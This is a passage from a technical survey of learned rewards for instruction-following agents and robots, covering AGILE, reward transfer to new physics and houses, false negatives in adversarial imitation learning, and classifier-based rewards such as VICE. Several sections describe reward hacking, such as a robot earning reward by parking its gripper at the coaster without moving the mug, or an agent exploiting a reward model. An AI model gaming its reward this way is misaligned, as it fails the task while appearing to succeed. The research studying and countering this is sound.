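AGILE's designers expected knowledge of the goal to transfer better than knowledge of how to reach it. If they are right, a developer could keep the reward model when circumstances change and retrain only the policy.

New instructions are the mildest kind of change. When Bahdanau and colleagues held out a random 10% of the relations instructions from training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. This shows that the agent had not simply memorized whole instructions, but the test is easy. Every word in the held-out instructions also appears in many others, and some of the held-out instructions have exact synonyms. For example, "be east of the square" and "have the square to your west" are separate instructions with the same goal states.

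In a second experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues changed the physics of the world by making all red squares immovable after normal training. An agent told to put a red square above a blue circle now had to move the circle under the square. Almost every instruction was still possible, and the goal states looked the same as before. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to continue training the policy in the altered world, which raised success to 69.3%.

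The retraining recovered 38% of the loss without any new examples. Why it didn't recover the rest is unclear. The policy might have needed more training, or the frozen reward model might have given it inaccurate rewards. Retraining another copy of the policy on the programmed reward would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that result.

A policy trained without immovable blocks is bound to do badly when they appear, whatever reward it trained on, and the retrained policy had extra practice, so these numbers also don't show that the reward model outperformed the policy. The reward model provides a signal for further training when nobody is available to judge the results. Immovable blocks are also about the easiest test of that signal, because they change the route but not the appearance of the goal, whereas a different room or camera changes both.

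### Why it helps to leave actions out of the reward

There is a theoretical reason to expect AGILE's kind of reward to survive a change in physics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known ambiguity in rewards inferred from demonstrations. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward r for going from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

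r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long episode, the added terms cancel out except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every course of action gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is the same under both rewards. An observer therefore can't tell from demonstrations of that policy which of the two rewards the expert was pursuing. Adding terms like these is called reward shaping, and it can speed up learning by rewarding progress along the way.

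The problem comes when the learned reward depends on both the state and the action. Suppose a maze has a wall in the middle and the only way around it is on the left. The reward may then include a bonus for turning left at the wall, since turning left leads closer to the goal. The bonus does no harm in the original maze. But if somebody moves the wall so that only the right side is open, the agent still gets the bonus for turning left and keeps turning left into a dead end.

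Fu, Luo and Levine prove that a reward based on the state alone avoids this if the true reward also depends only on the state and the world satisfies a technical condition about which states can follow from which. Under these conditions, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy equals the true one, apart from a constant, and so leads to the right behaviour in any physics. Conversely, they prove that a reward must depend only on the state to be safe under every possible physics.

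They tested this with such a maze. When they moved the wall, only the agent retrained on their method's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to run forwards, and then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the original expert with GAIL couldn't move the damaged robot forwards and scored −58.8. Retraining on the learned reward produced a new gait, in which the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. This scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 from retraining on the true reward.

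This result favours reward models like AGILE's, which take the state and the instruction but no action. The proof doesn't strictly cover AGILE, though, because AGILE only classifies outcomes and never tries to explain an expert's behaviour. The curriculum hypothesis also raises a doubt about reuse, because Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that their reward model learned a form of shaped reward, and shaping can go wrong in a new world. In GridLU, most of the shaping had probably gone by the end of training, when the reward model agreed with the checker up to 99.5% of the time.

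### New houses

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued for transferring rewards, using more realistic surroundings. In simulated houses, an agent was given templated commands to go to an object or a room ("go to X") or to move an object from one place to another ("move X to Y"). The dataset contained 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with 14 kinds of object. The agent saw in four directions, and every pixel was already labelled with the kind of object it showed, so the agent didn't have to learn to recognise objects.

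For example, the reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while the right sequence of steps differs from house to house.

They used full demonstrations instead of example goal states, with ten for each training task. A program generated these demonstrations by computing the best possible route. They also gave the training program a complete map of every training house, so it can calculate the best policy for the current reward exactly, without trial and error. It then raises the reward of situations that are more common in the demonstrations than under that policy, and lowers the reward of those that are less common. The finished reward network takes only the views and the command, so it doesn't need the map.

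The table gives the percentage of tasks each method solved. For the learned rewards, Fu and colleagues again computed the best policy exactly, using a map of each house.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from the best actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL, trained with the maps | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
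| Reward learned by Fu and colleagues | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward network trained directly on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, the learned reward led to success more than four times as often as the copied policy did. Apart from confusing objects and places, the learned reward's most common error was to reward the agent for reaching the destination while still holding the object. Some commands were ambiguous because a house could have two beds.

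The comparison favors the planner, however, because it had a map, while the copied policy had to act in an unfamiliar house straight away. Fu and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which an agent without a map used the frozen reward to learn in the new house by trial and error. That agent solved 8.0% of the tasks, no better than the copied policy.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, is useful for thinking about this gap because it divides the error in a new environment into two sources, a faulty estimate of the reward and imperfect knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. In the houses, exact planning removes the second source. Trial and error brings it back, and even the network trained directly on the true reward then reached only 9.2%. The quality of the reward hardly matters in that case, because an agent that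 moves at random almost never finds the goal.

To get around this, Fu and colleagues added a shaping term, computed from the map, to guide the agent towards the goal. The network trained on the true reward reached 57.5%, but the one trained on the reward learned from demonstrations reached only 14.9%. They suggest that the learned reward is noisy. A planner that has access to the large reward at the fruit bowl ignores small errors elsewhere in the house, but an agent that hasn't found the bowl yet has only those errors to learn from.

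This suggests that an agent can't simply practise in one setting using a reward learned in another. The knowledge of the goal partly transferred, but the agent couldn't use it without guidance on how to reach that goal.

AGILE did poorly in these houses, failing every task that involved moving an object. Fu and colleagues blame the difficulty of learning a reward by trial and error, when the other methods could plan exactly. On the navigation tasks, though, AGILE's success fell only from 40.9% in training to 30.6% in new houses, while the copied policy fell from 61.6% to 17.2% and Fu and colleagues' own reward from 69.7% to 39.4%. AGILE kept the largest share of its training success, as its designers would have hoped, but it may have learned only the easiest tasks, which would be easy in any house.

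### New buildings, with directions that people wrote

A program generated all the instructions in GridLU and in the simulated houses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) instead used directions written by people, from the Room-2-Room dataset. The dataset contains photographs from 90 real buildings and 7,189 routes through them. Three people described each route, using 29 words on average. The agent moves from one viewpoint to the next and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the right place.

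Zhou and Small, who worked at Amazon, again relied on full demonstrations. Their method extends the one that Fu, Luo and Levine tested on the maze and the ant by adding the instruction and the action to the reward's inputs. They also trained a network to write directions for a given route. This let them turn the agent's own exploration into extra training data, by treating each route as the correct response to the directions the network wrote for it.

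When the machine-written directions appeared only among the positive examples, the reward model learned to recognise them and gave high rewards whenever they appeared, whatever the agent did. Success in known buildings dropped from 0.449 to 0.427. It rose to 0.504 when machine-written directions also appeared among the negative examples. Any reward model trained to separate two sets of data, including AGILE's, can learn this kind of shortcut.

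The full method had a success rate of 0.530 in known buildings and 0.357 in new ones. Copying the demonstrations gave 0.445 and 0.300, so the learned reward helped in both, but it didn't close the gap between them. Zhou and Small therefore added a stage in which an agent with no instructions explored the new buildings, imitating the moves in the demonstrations. The direction-writing network then described 15,000 of the agent's routes, which became new demonstrations for another million steps of training. Success in new buildings rose to 0.491. When the exploring agent chose its moves at random, the same procedure reached only 0.347.

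This is a big improvement, and no one had to describe or demonstrate anything in the new buildings. But the researchers retrained the reward model along with the policy, so the result isn't evidence that a learned reward can be reused unchanged.

AGILE also did badly here, with 0.231 in known buildings and 0.253 in new ones. Zhou and Small think its all-or-nothing reward may be one of the main reasons, since an agent rarely reaches the right spot in a large building by chance. If so, the mistaken early rewards that seem to have helped in GridLU weren't enough here. AGILE was probably also held back by having only one goal state for each written instruction, against about 130 in its best GridLU runs. The type of instruction probably hurt it too. The method is better suited to instructions that describe a result, such as "tidy the room", but these directions mostly describe a route, with turns,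 corridors and landmarks to pass, so an example of the final view leaves out most of their content.

### One training world or several

Reward transfer is still an open problem in 2026. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes it as unreliable when an agent meets a new combination of goal and physics. Recent work suggests that how well a reward transfers depends largely on how varied the training worlds are.

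Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. They inferred a reward from 100 demonstrations, computed the best policy for it in each of 1,000 unseen worlds, and recorded the largest shortfall from the best possible return. When all the demonstrations came from one world, the shortfall was 18.2 (in hundredths of a unit of return). Copying the expert in that world gave a shortfall of 15.1, so inferring the reward did not help. When the demonstrations came from ten worlds with quite different physics, the shortfall for the inferred reward was only about 3.

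Variety also helped copying. A method that copies experts from varied worlds into a single policy had a shortfall of 4.9, not far behind reward learning. Reward learning had a clearer advantage when some of the training worlds were alike and others were outliers. In that case, the copied policy's shortfall was 24.5, and the best reward-learning method's was 12.6.

These rewards could depend on the action, so the result fits the theory about shaping, in which a single world leaves too many possible rewards and most of them fail elsewhere. AGILE rules out many of these by ignoring actions, but a classifier trained in one place can still rely on features specific to that place. Examples from several rooms should help, although neither GridLU task tests this.

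In these experiments, the most informative worlds were sometimes ones where the expert could not succeed. In a second test, Villin and colleagues let their algorithm choose which of 100 random mazes the expert should demonstrate in next. It often picked mazes where walls blocked off every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal wanders evenly, which reveals that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. When the algorithm chose the mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

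## When the agent's successes are labelled as failures: the BabyAI experiments

AGILE labels the agent's states as failures, which becomes a problem once many of them are successes. Its filter kept the effect small in GridLU, but the problem comes from the loss itself, and we can work out when it starts with a little algebra.

### When success stops earning a reward

An ideal reward model, as already noted, only compares how common a pair of instruction and state is among the examples and among the agent's stored states. If these shares are p_examples and p_agent, the pair adds this much to the loss:

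−p_examples · log D − p_agent · log(1 − D)

The slope of this expression with respect to D is −p_examples / D + p_agent / (1 − D). Setting the slope to zero gives the best possible output:

D = p_examples / (p_examples + p_agent)

So if the agent produces a perfectly good result often enough, D for that result falls below 0.5 and AGILE stops rewarding it.

An invented case shows how often is too often. Suppose an instruction has N acceptable results and the examples cover them evenly, so that each makes up 1/N of the examples. A share q of the agent's stored states are successes, but the agent only ever produces a fraction k of the acceptable results, again evenly. Each result it does produce then makes up q/(kN) of its states, so for those results

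D = (1/N) / (1/N + q/(kN)) = 1 / (1 + q/k)

This falls below 0.5 once q is larger than k. For example, a two-by-two square fits into a 5×5 grid in 16 places. An agent that always builds its square in the top-left corner has k = 1/16 and loses its reward once more than 6.25% of its stored states are successes.

| Acceptable results the agent produces, k | D when q = 10% | D when q = 50% | D when q = 90% |
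|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| All of them | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Squares in the other 15 places never appear among the agent's states, so D stays at 1 for them. The agent can earn rewards again by switching to another corner, until its successes there fill the buffer too. By then the old squares may have dropped out of the buffer, so the agent can earn rewards in the first corner again. These changes in reward have nothing to do with the instruction, since the person who asked for a square doesn't care where it goes.

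An agent that spreads its squares evenly over all 16 places does better, but at a 90% success rate its margin above the threshold is only 0.03. A real network has a limited set of examples and can lower its loss by memorising them, which could easily push other, equally good squares below the threshold.

This is close to a worst case. A network that has learned to recognise squares anywhere on the grid can't easily give one corner a much lower score than the others, and AGILE's limit on the size of the weights makes that even harder. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm the false negatives do in practice.

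### Taking the successes out

The BabyAI experiments come from *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), which Bahdanau, AGILE's first author, co-wrote. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent sees only the 7×7 cells in front of it and receives instructions in simple English. The three main tasks were to go to an object ("go to the yellow key"), to pick up an object identified by its location ("pick up a box in front of you") and to put one object next to another ("put the green ball next to the red key").

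The positive examples were full demonstrations, including actions, whereas AGILE uses only goal states. The baseline, GAIL with an instruction added, labelled all of the agent's episodes as failures.

To decide how much data to use, Żołna and colleagues first measured how many demonstrations plain copying needed to succeed more than 99% of the time. It needed 125,000 for "go to", 354,000 for "pick up" and 250,000 for "put next". They then tried each method on each task with the full number of demonstrations, an eighth of it and a 64th of it.

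Their diagnostic test, Oracle Filtering, uses the true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and remove them from the negative examples. The agent never receives this reward. The table gives success rates in per cent with a 64th of the data (about 2,000, 5,500 and 3,900 demonstrations). The last row is their proposed remedy, which doesn't use the true reward.

| Method | Go to | Pick up | Put next |
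|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| Baseline GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| GAIL with true successes removed from the negatives | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| Wrong-instruction negatives, plus a check for unfinished episodes | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

The baseline was no better than copying on any task and worse on two. Even with all the demonstrations, it reached only 94.9% on "put next", where copying reached 99.9%. Removing the false negatives greatly improved the results on the first two tasks.

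The filter helped a lot on "put next", even though the baseline agent succeeded in barely a quarter of its episodes. False negatives can harm an agent that usually fails because, by the formula above, they become a problem once q exceeds k, and k can be tiny here. The reward model judges whole episodes, and there are an enormous number of ways to walk to a ball, carry it across a room and put it down. An agent that tends to do this in one way covers very few of them.

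Some of the improvement in the diagnostic could come from extra information. Deciding which episodes to remove requires a correct judgement of every episode, which indirectly gives the reward model a great deal of information that the baseline lacks. The result in the last row of the table is more convincing because that method avoids most false negatives without anyone judging the agent's episodes.

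### Negatives with the wrong instruction

The remedy requires the agent to have many instructions. Suppose the agent has just tried to put the green ball next to the red key, and nobody knows whether it succeeded. The program pairs the episode with another instruction chosen at random, such as "put the blue box next to the grey ball". The episode almost certainly doesn't satisfy that instruction, so the program can safely label the new pair as a failure. Żołna and colleagues call this Fake Conditioning, and some current reward models for robots use the same method.

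In the earlier formula, q is replaced by ε, the share of mismatched pairs that satisfy their new instruction by accident, so D for the agent's successes is 1 / (1 + ε/k). Unlike q, ε doesn't rise towards 1 as the agent improves, because it depends mainly on how much the instructions overlap.

With household chores, ε could be large. A thoroughly tidied room usually has a made bed and a clear desk. If the program pairs that room with "make the bed" and labels it a failure, it creates the kind of false negative it was supposed to avoid. To keep ε small, someone would have to choose instructions so that carrying out one seldom fulfils another.

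The method also loses an advantage of AGILE, whose reward model trains on failures at the instruction the agent was actually following. If the agent drops the ball two cells from the key, the program stores that episode as a failure at some unrelated task, so the reward model doesn't directly learn that two cells is too far. And if the wrong instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room, the reward model can detect the mismatch from the first observation and ignore what the agent does.

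Żołna and colleagues therefore trained a second discriminator, the Done Detector, to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones cut short, each paired with its original instruction. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards. On "put next" with 1/64 of the data, training with wrong-instruction negatives alone reached 91.4%, and adding the Done Detector raised this to 98.2%.

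Even the 91.4% is well above the 66.7% from removing the true successes. The paper doesn't explain why an approximate fix beats a perfect filter. Perhaps the reward model can often recognise a failed episode by its clumsiness, whatever the instruction was, but can reject a competent episode with the wrong instruction only by comparing the episode with the instruction. Training on such mismatches would then teach the model to use the instruction.

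Two variations give more direct evidence about the labels:

- Adding a discriminator that separates the agent's episodes from the demonstrations without seeing any instruction brings the false negatives back. On "put next" with a 64th of the data, this cut success from 91.4% to 59.4%. With all the data it did no harm.
- Pairing the demonstrations with wrong instructions, and leaving out the agent's episodes altogether, removes the adversarial part of the training. This reached 91.0% with a 64th of the data but only 53.1% with all of it. Żołna and colleagues think the agent exploited a reward model that had never been trained on its behaviour. Adding the Done Detector brought the second figure up to 99.6%.

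These are averages over three training runs, so one bad run could account for much of the 53.1%. Still, the result fits AGILE's reason for taking its examples of failure from the agent's own attempts.

AGILE could use wrong-instruction negatives unchanged, because they require only states and instructions. Copying the Done Detector would be harder, since a photograph of a finished room doesn't come with photographs of the same room half finished. The nearest substitute would be the starting states of the agent's episodes, in which the task is almost always unfinished.

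When there is only one instruction, there are no others to use as wrong instructions, but the agent's successes can still be labelled as failures. With "go to the red ball" as the only instruction, the baseline succeeded 78.5% of the time on the smallest dataset, and filtering out the true successes raised this to 99.7%. Żołna and colleagues also trained an agent on "go to" instructions for all kinds of objects and then tested it on the red ball. It succeeded 98.9% of the time, even though the total number of demonstrations was the same and only some of them involved a red ball. Someone who cares only about tidying might therefore benefit from collecting examples of other chores too, provided that the results of the chores don't overlap much.

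### Tasks that the last view can't settle

Two of the three BabyAI tasks cannot be judged from the agent's last observation. In "pick up a box in front of you", "in front" refers to where the agent started. In "put the green ball next to the red key", the agent has to move the ball, but the last observation can look the same if it moved the key instead.

AGILE's reward model could not learn these instructions from any number of example goal states, because it receives one state at a time and that state doesn't show whether the instruction was followed. Ordinary requests can have the same problem. For example, whether someone has put the chairs back where they found them depends on where the chairs were. Adding a picture of the starting state would settle many such cases, but not those that depend on what happened in between.

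Żołna and colleagues used a discriminator with memory that processes the whole episode, including the actions, and they rewarded the agent only at the end. They also tried training the baseline's discriminator on incomplete episodes, counting the early parts of demonstrations as positive examples. With all the data, this reduced success on "put next" from 94.9% to 85.0%. It probably did so by introducing the opposite error, labelling unfinished attempts as successes, since an expert halfway to the ball hasn't yet done what the instruction asks.

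The agent's success depended heavily on being able to end episodes itself. BabyAI normally stops an episode when the task is solved, but that would reveal the true reward, so Żołna and colleagues added a "done" action at the end of every demonstration and let the agent end an episode by choosing it. When they removed this ability, the success rate with an eighth of the data fell from 99.7% to 63.8% on "go to", from 99.2% to 47.3% on "pick up" and from 99.6% to 15.9% on "put next".

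They attribute the benefit to richer data, because shorter episodes let the agent attempt more tasks in the same number of steps. Training lasted at most 48 hours, so slow data collection alone could lower the final score. Another cause may be that an agent that can't stop keeps moving after it has put the ball down, which no demonstration does, so the discriminator can easily tell the two apart. AGILE worked without a "done" action in GridLU, where its reward model scored each state separately and the agent could stay where it was.

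Stopping an episode early also limits how many successful states enter the negative examples. An earlier paper by Żołna and others, *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), had done this with a simulated robot arm that lifted, boxed and stacked cubes. They compared three rules for ending an episode: after 50 steps, when the discriminator's scores suggested success, or when the true reward did. The last rule was clearly the best, which again points to false negatives as the cause, but it requires the true reward function, which isn't available when the reward has to be learned.

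### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) proposed a remedy that works with a single task. They treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and use a method that statisticians developed for such data.

Suppose that a share η of the agent's states are successes, and that these successes are distributed like the examples. The average of any quantity over the agent's states is then η times its average over the examples, plus 1 − η times its average over the failures. Applying this to −log(1 − D), the penalty for scoring a failure highly, and rearranging gives

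(1 − η) · E over failures [ −log(1 − D) ] = E over ℬ [ −log(1 − D) ] − η · E over 𝒟 [ −log(1 − D) ]

The right-hand side uses only the agent's states, ℬ, and the examples, 𝒟. It therefore measures how well the reward model rejects failures without anyone having to identify a failure. The full loss is

L = η · E over 𝒟 [ −log D ] + max( −β, E over ℬ [ −log(1 − D) ] − η · E over 𝒟 [ −log(1 − D) ] )

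The max puts a floor under the second part, at or a little below zero. The true penalty can't be negative, but a flexible network can make the estimate as negative as it likes. It only has to memorise the examples and give them outputs very close to 1, which makes the subtracted term enormous. (Anyone implementing this should start from the paper's general formula, because the version written out in logarithms swaps the averages over the agent's states and the demonstrations.)

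Xu and Denil tested the loss on a simulated walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack two cubes. The reward models worked from camera images. A trained expert program produced the positive examples, which were 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Every method did well at walking. On lifting, the new loss brought the agent close to the expert's performance, and did so faster than GAIL, even though GAIL made the same heavy use of distorted training images to discourage memorising. On stacking, the new loss didn't reach the expert's level but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

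To see what went wrong, they also tested both discriminators during training on the lifting task, using expert demonstrations that neither had trained on. GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of these as successes as the agent improved, while the new one continued to accept them all. Both correctly rejected a separate set of failures. GAIL's discriminator had therefore come to reject the expert's own successful lifts because they weren't in its training set.

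The drawback is that someone has to choose η. On the lifting task, the discriminator rejected everything when η was too low and accepted everything when it was too high. A value of 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil kept η fixed throughout training, although they note that it should rise as the agent improves. AGILE's ρ has the same problem.

The assumption about how successes are distributed is also doubtful. For the agent that builds every square in one corner, the ideal output under this loss is ηk/q, capped at 1. If η is set correctly, to q, the output is k, which is 1/16, so the agent still gets no reward when the threshold is 0.5. With η = 0.5, the output drops below the threshold once q exceeds k, just as it does with the ordinary loss. Much of the improvement on the robot tasks therefore probably comes from the floor, which discourages memorising, and from Xu and Denil's use of a graded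 reward in place of AGILE's threshold.

*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) later applied the idea to a fixed collection of recordings. It uses a positive-unlabelled discriminator to pick out "safe" negatives from the collection, then trains a second discriminator on those. The results were not sensitive to the assumed share of successes, which is encouraging, but a fixed collection is an easier case because the true share doesn't change during training.

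### False negatives in 2025 and 2026

The same labelling problem also arises with language models when a reward model learns to tell an expert's answers from the language model's own. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert text as good and all model text as bad mostly teaches the reward model to recognise style. They instead labelled the language model's solutions as good whenever the final answer matched the expert's. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

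Relabelling gives a large gain here, but comparing final answers amounts to having a simple checker. This works for arithmetic because correct solutions to a problem end in the same number, but it doesn't carry over to tidying a room, since two tidy rooms can look quite different. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) is closer to Xu and Denil's approach because it takes one answer from a stronger model as the positive example and treats the smaller model's answers as unlabelled.

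If a reliable checker does exist, successes can be the right negatives. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a program checks whether an answer is correct, and the discriminator compares only the model's correct answers with human ones. The discriminator is meant to learn what else distinguishes human answers, and obviously wrong answers would interfere with that. Labelling correct answers as negatives does no harm there because an answer that fails the check can't earn the discriminator's reward.

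Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) tested this harm in a more controlled way, in robotics. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, they trained a discriminator to separate successful episodes from failed ones. The true success signal came from the simulator or, on a real robot arm, from a person. As the robot improved, they added its new successes to the positive examples. In one experiment, on a simulated task with a can, they deliberately mixed successes into the negatives. The more they mixed in, the more slowly the robot learned.

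On that task and one other, however, ordinary GAIL, which counts all of the agent's episodes as negatives, did as well as their method when both started from 200 demonstrations. Tsao and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy began with no successes and the tasks were simple enough to learn from a few examples. False negatives apparently matter much less when the agent can learn the task before many of them accumulate.

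The discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether developers have this problem. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a large robot policy to put objects on a plate, with a discriminator that compared it with a more capable teacher. In an early version, the discriminator distinguished the two with an accuracy of nearly 0.998, and the policy's success rate fell slightly, from 26.2% to 25.4%. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy was 0.7–0.8 didn't help either. A later run with a much higher learning rate for the policy reached 68.8% with a discriminator recipe that had previously produced no improvement, and their best run reached 76.6%. They could tell these runs apart only because the simulator had a programmed test of success.

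## Robots taught with pictures of the finished task

The simplest way to turn pictures into a reward is to train a classifier on them before the robot starts practising. A person takes pictures of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and other pictures in which the mug is somewhere else. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and the robot then practises with the classifier's output as its reward. The classifier stays fixed during practice, whereas adversarial training would keep updating it.

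In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried this on a real robot arm, which had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The arm failed all ten test trials of each task.

### How a policy fools a fixed classifier

AGILE takes its failure examples from the agent because a fixed set leaves gaps. The plain classifier uses a fixed set, so it has this weakness. Suppose the failure pictures come from an arm moving at random, which rarely gets near the coaster. In the success pictures, the gripper is always next to the coaster because it has just pushed the mug there. The classifier can then tell the two sets apart by the gripper's position alone. A robot trained on the classifier's output could earn full reward by moving its gripper to the coaster and leaving the mug where it was.

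High accuracy on test pictures doesn't rule this out. If the classifier wrongly accepts one state in a thousand, a random sample of pictures will rarely reveal the mistake. But reinforcement learning searches for states with high scores, so the robot may well end up in that state.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) encountered the problem in simulation, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. A four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. They trained the classifier on 500 success states and 500 states from a robot moving at random. In one version, the trained robot finished an average of 2.7 metres from the spot. In another, it finished 3.9 metres away, so it had moved in the wrong direction.

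### Reward as the probability of an event

Fu and colleagues proposed a remedy, VICE, named after the initials of their title. It starts from a particular interpretation of the reward. Let eₜ = 1 mean that some event, such as the mug being on the coaster, happens at step t. The reward is the logarithm of the event's probability:

r(sₜ, aₜ) = log p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so an agent that maximises the sum of these rewards maximises the probability that the event happens at every step. That makes sense for a robot balancing on a unicycle, but not for the mug, which can't be on the coaster from the start.

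VICE therefore offers three objectives, which Fu and colleagues call queries. They require the event at every step (ALL), at one particular step (AT) or at least once (ANY). For example, a robot might have two possible plans for an episode of three steps. Under plan A, the probabilities of the event at the three steps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Under plan B, the probability is 0.5 at each step.

| Query | Probability to maximise | Plan A | Plan B |
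|---|---|---|---|
| ALL: at every step | p₁ · p₂ · p₃ | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| AT: at step 3 | p₃ | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| ANY: at least once | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) | 0.955 | 0.875 |

ALL favours the plan that is never very good or very bad, while the other two favour the plan that will probably complete the task. Fu and colleagues expect ANY to be the most widely useful.

A learning algorithm can compute the ANY probability backwards from the end of the episode. If Bₜ is the probability that the event happens at step t or later, then

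Bₜ = pₜ + (1 − pₜ) · Bₜ₊₁

For plan A, this gives 0.9 at step 3, then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 at step 2, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955 at step 1. The full method also averages over what might happen next and uses the logarithm of the result as the value of an action. For ALL, the rule is Bₜ = pₜ · Bₜ₊₁.

Fu and colleagues tested the queries separately from the learning of probabilities by writing the probabilities by hand, as a function of distance from a target. A simulated arm had to throw a block at the target. The block's average distance from the target was almost the same under ANY (0.61) and ALL (0.59), but its smallest distance was lower under ANY (0.25) than under ALL (0.36). They report the same pattern for a simulated running robot, but the robot's figures can't all be right, because its smallest distance under ALL (2.01) is larger than its average distance (1.33).

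ANY can overestimate the probability of success when its probabilities come from a classifier, because the formula treats every step as an independent chance to succeed. If the classifier gives a state a probability of 0.1 and the robot stays there for 30 steps, the formula puts the probability of success at 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. But the 0.1 reflects uncertainty about whether the state counts as success at all, and staying there longer doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

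### Negatives from the policy's own states

The user seldom knows the probability of the event, so VICE learns it from examples of states in which the event has happened. It trains a discriminator of this form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is the output of a neural network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The program already knows π, so training only has to find f. In theory, f ends up equal to the log-probability of the event, which is the reward. Rearranging the formula gives

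log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

so a policy that maximises the left-hand side collects the learned reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, much like AGILE's entropy bonus.

The discriminator's negative examples are the states the policy visits, as in AGILE's training loop, so they would soon include a gripper parked at the coaster. However, VICE handles one task at a time, and its networks don't take an instruction as input.

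Fu and colleagues justify this by treating f as a statistical model that should make the examples as probable as possible. Fitting such a model requires samples from it, which the policy provides. They acknowledge that the derivation ignores how the policy affects which states are visited, so the negatives are a biased sample. VICE also has no counterpart to AGILE's filter, so it counts the robot's successes as failures. Its reward is graded, though, so a good state loses reward gradually instead of dropping to zero at a threshold.

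They tested VICE on three simulated tasks. A point had to get through a maze (1,000 example states), the four-legged robot had to crawl to its spot (500), and an arm with seven joints had to push a cylinder to a target (10,000). The maze and pushing tasks used camera images. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. The last column shows ordinary reinforcement learning with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

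| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Crawling, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Crawling, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on every task, and by a wide margin on the two harder ones. The choice of query made little difference, so most of the improvement probably comes from the negative examples. On the harder tasks VICE also beat the true reward, as AGILE did in GridLU when the agent didn't use reward prediction. Fu and colleagues give a similar explanation: the learned probabilities rise as the robot approaches the goal, which gives it a signal to follow. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the arm and the cylinder.

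### Asking the user about the most convincing states

Thousands of example images and millions of practice steps are too many for a real robot. Singh and colleagues, three of whom had worked on VICE, set out to reduce both. They replaced the learning algorithm with soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience. They also paired each success picture with an action that the current policy would take, so users no longer had to supply one.

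At fixed intervals, the program shows the user one image from the robot's recent experience and asks whether the task is complete. This is meant to reduce the number of example pictures the user has to provide.

Singh and colleagues' program asks for a label on the image with the highest predicted probability of success. They found that a common rule in active learning (the study of which labels to ask for), choosing the case with the most uncertain classification, worked poorly. The questions are meant to stop the robot from exploiting the classifier, and only states with high scores can be wrongly rewarded. The classification of an image with a score of 0.5 may be more uncertain, but the robot isn't trying to reach that state.

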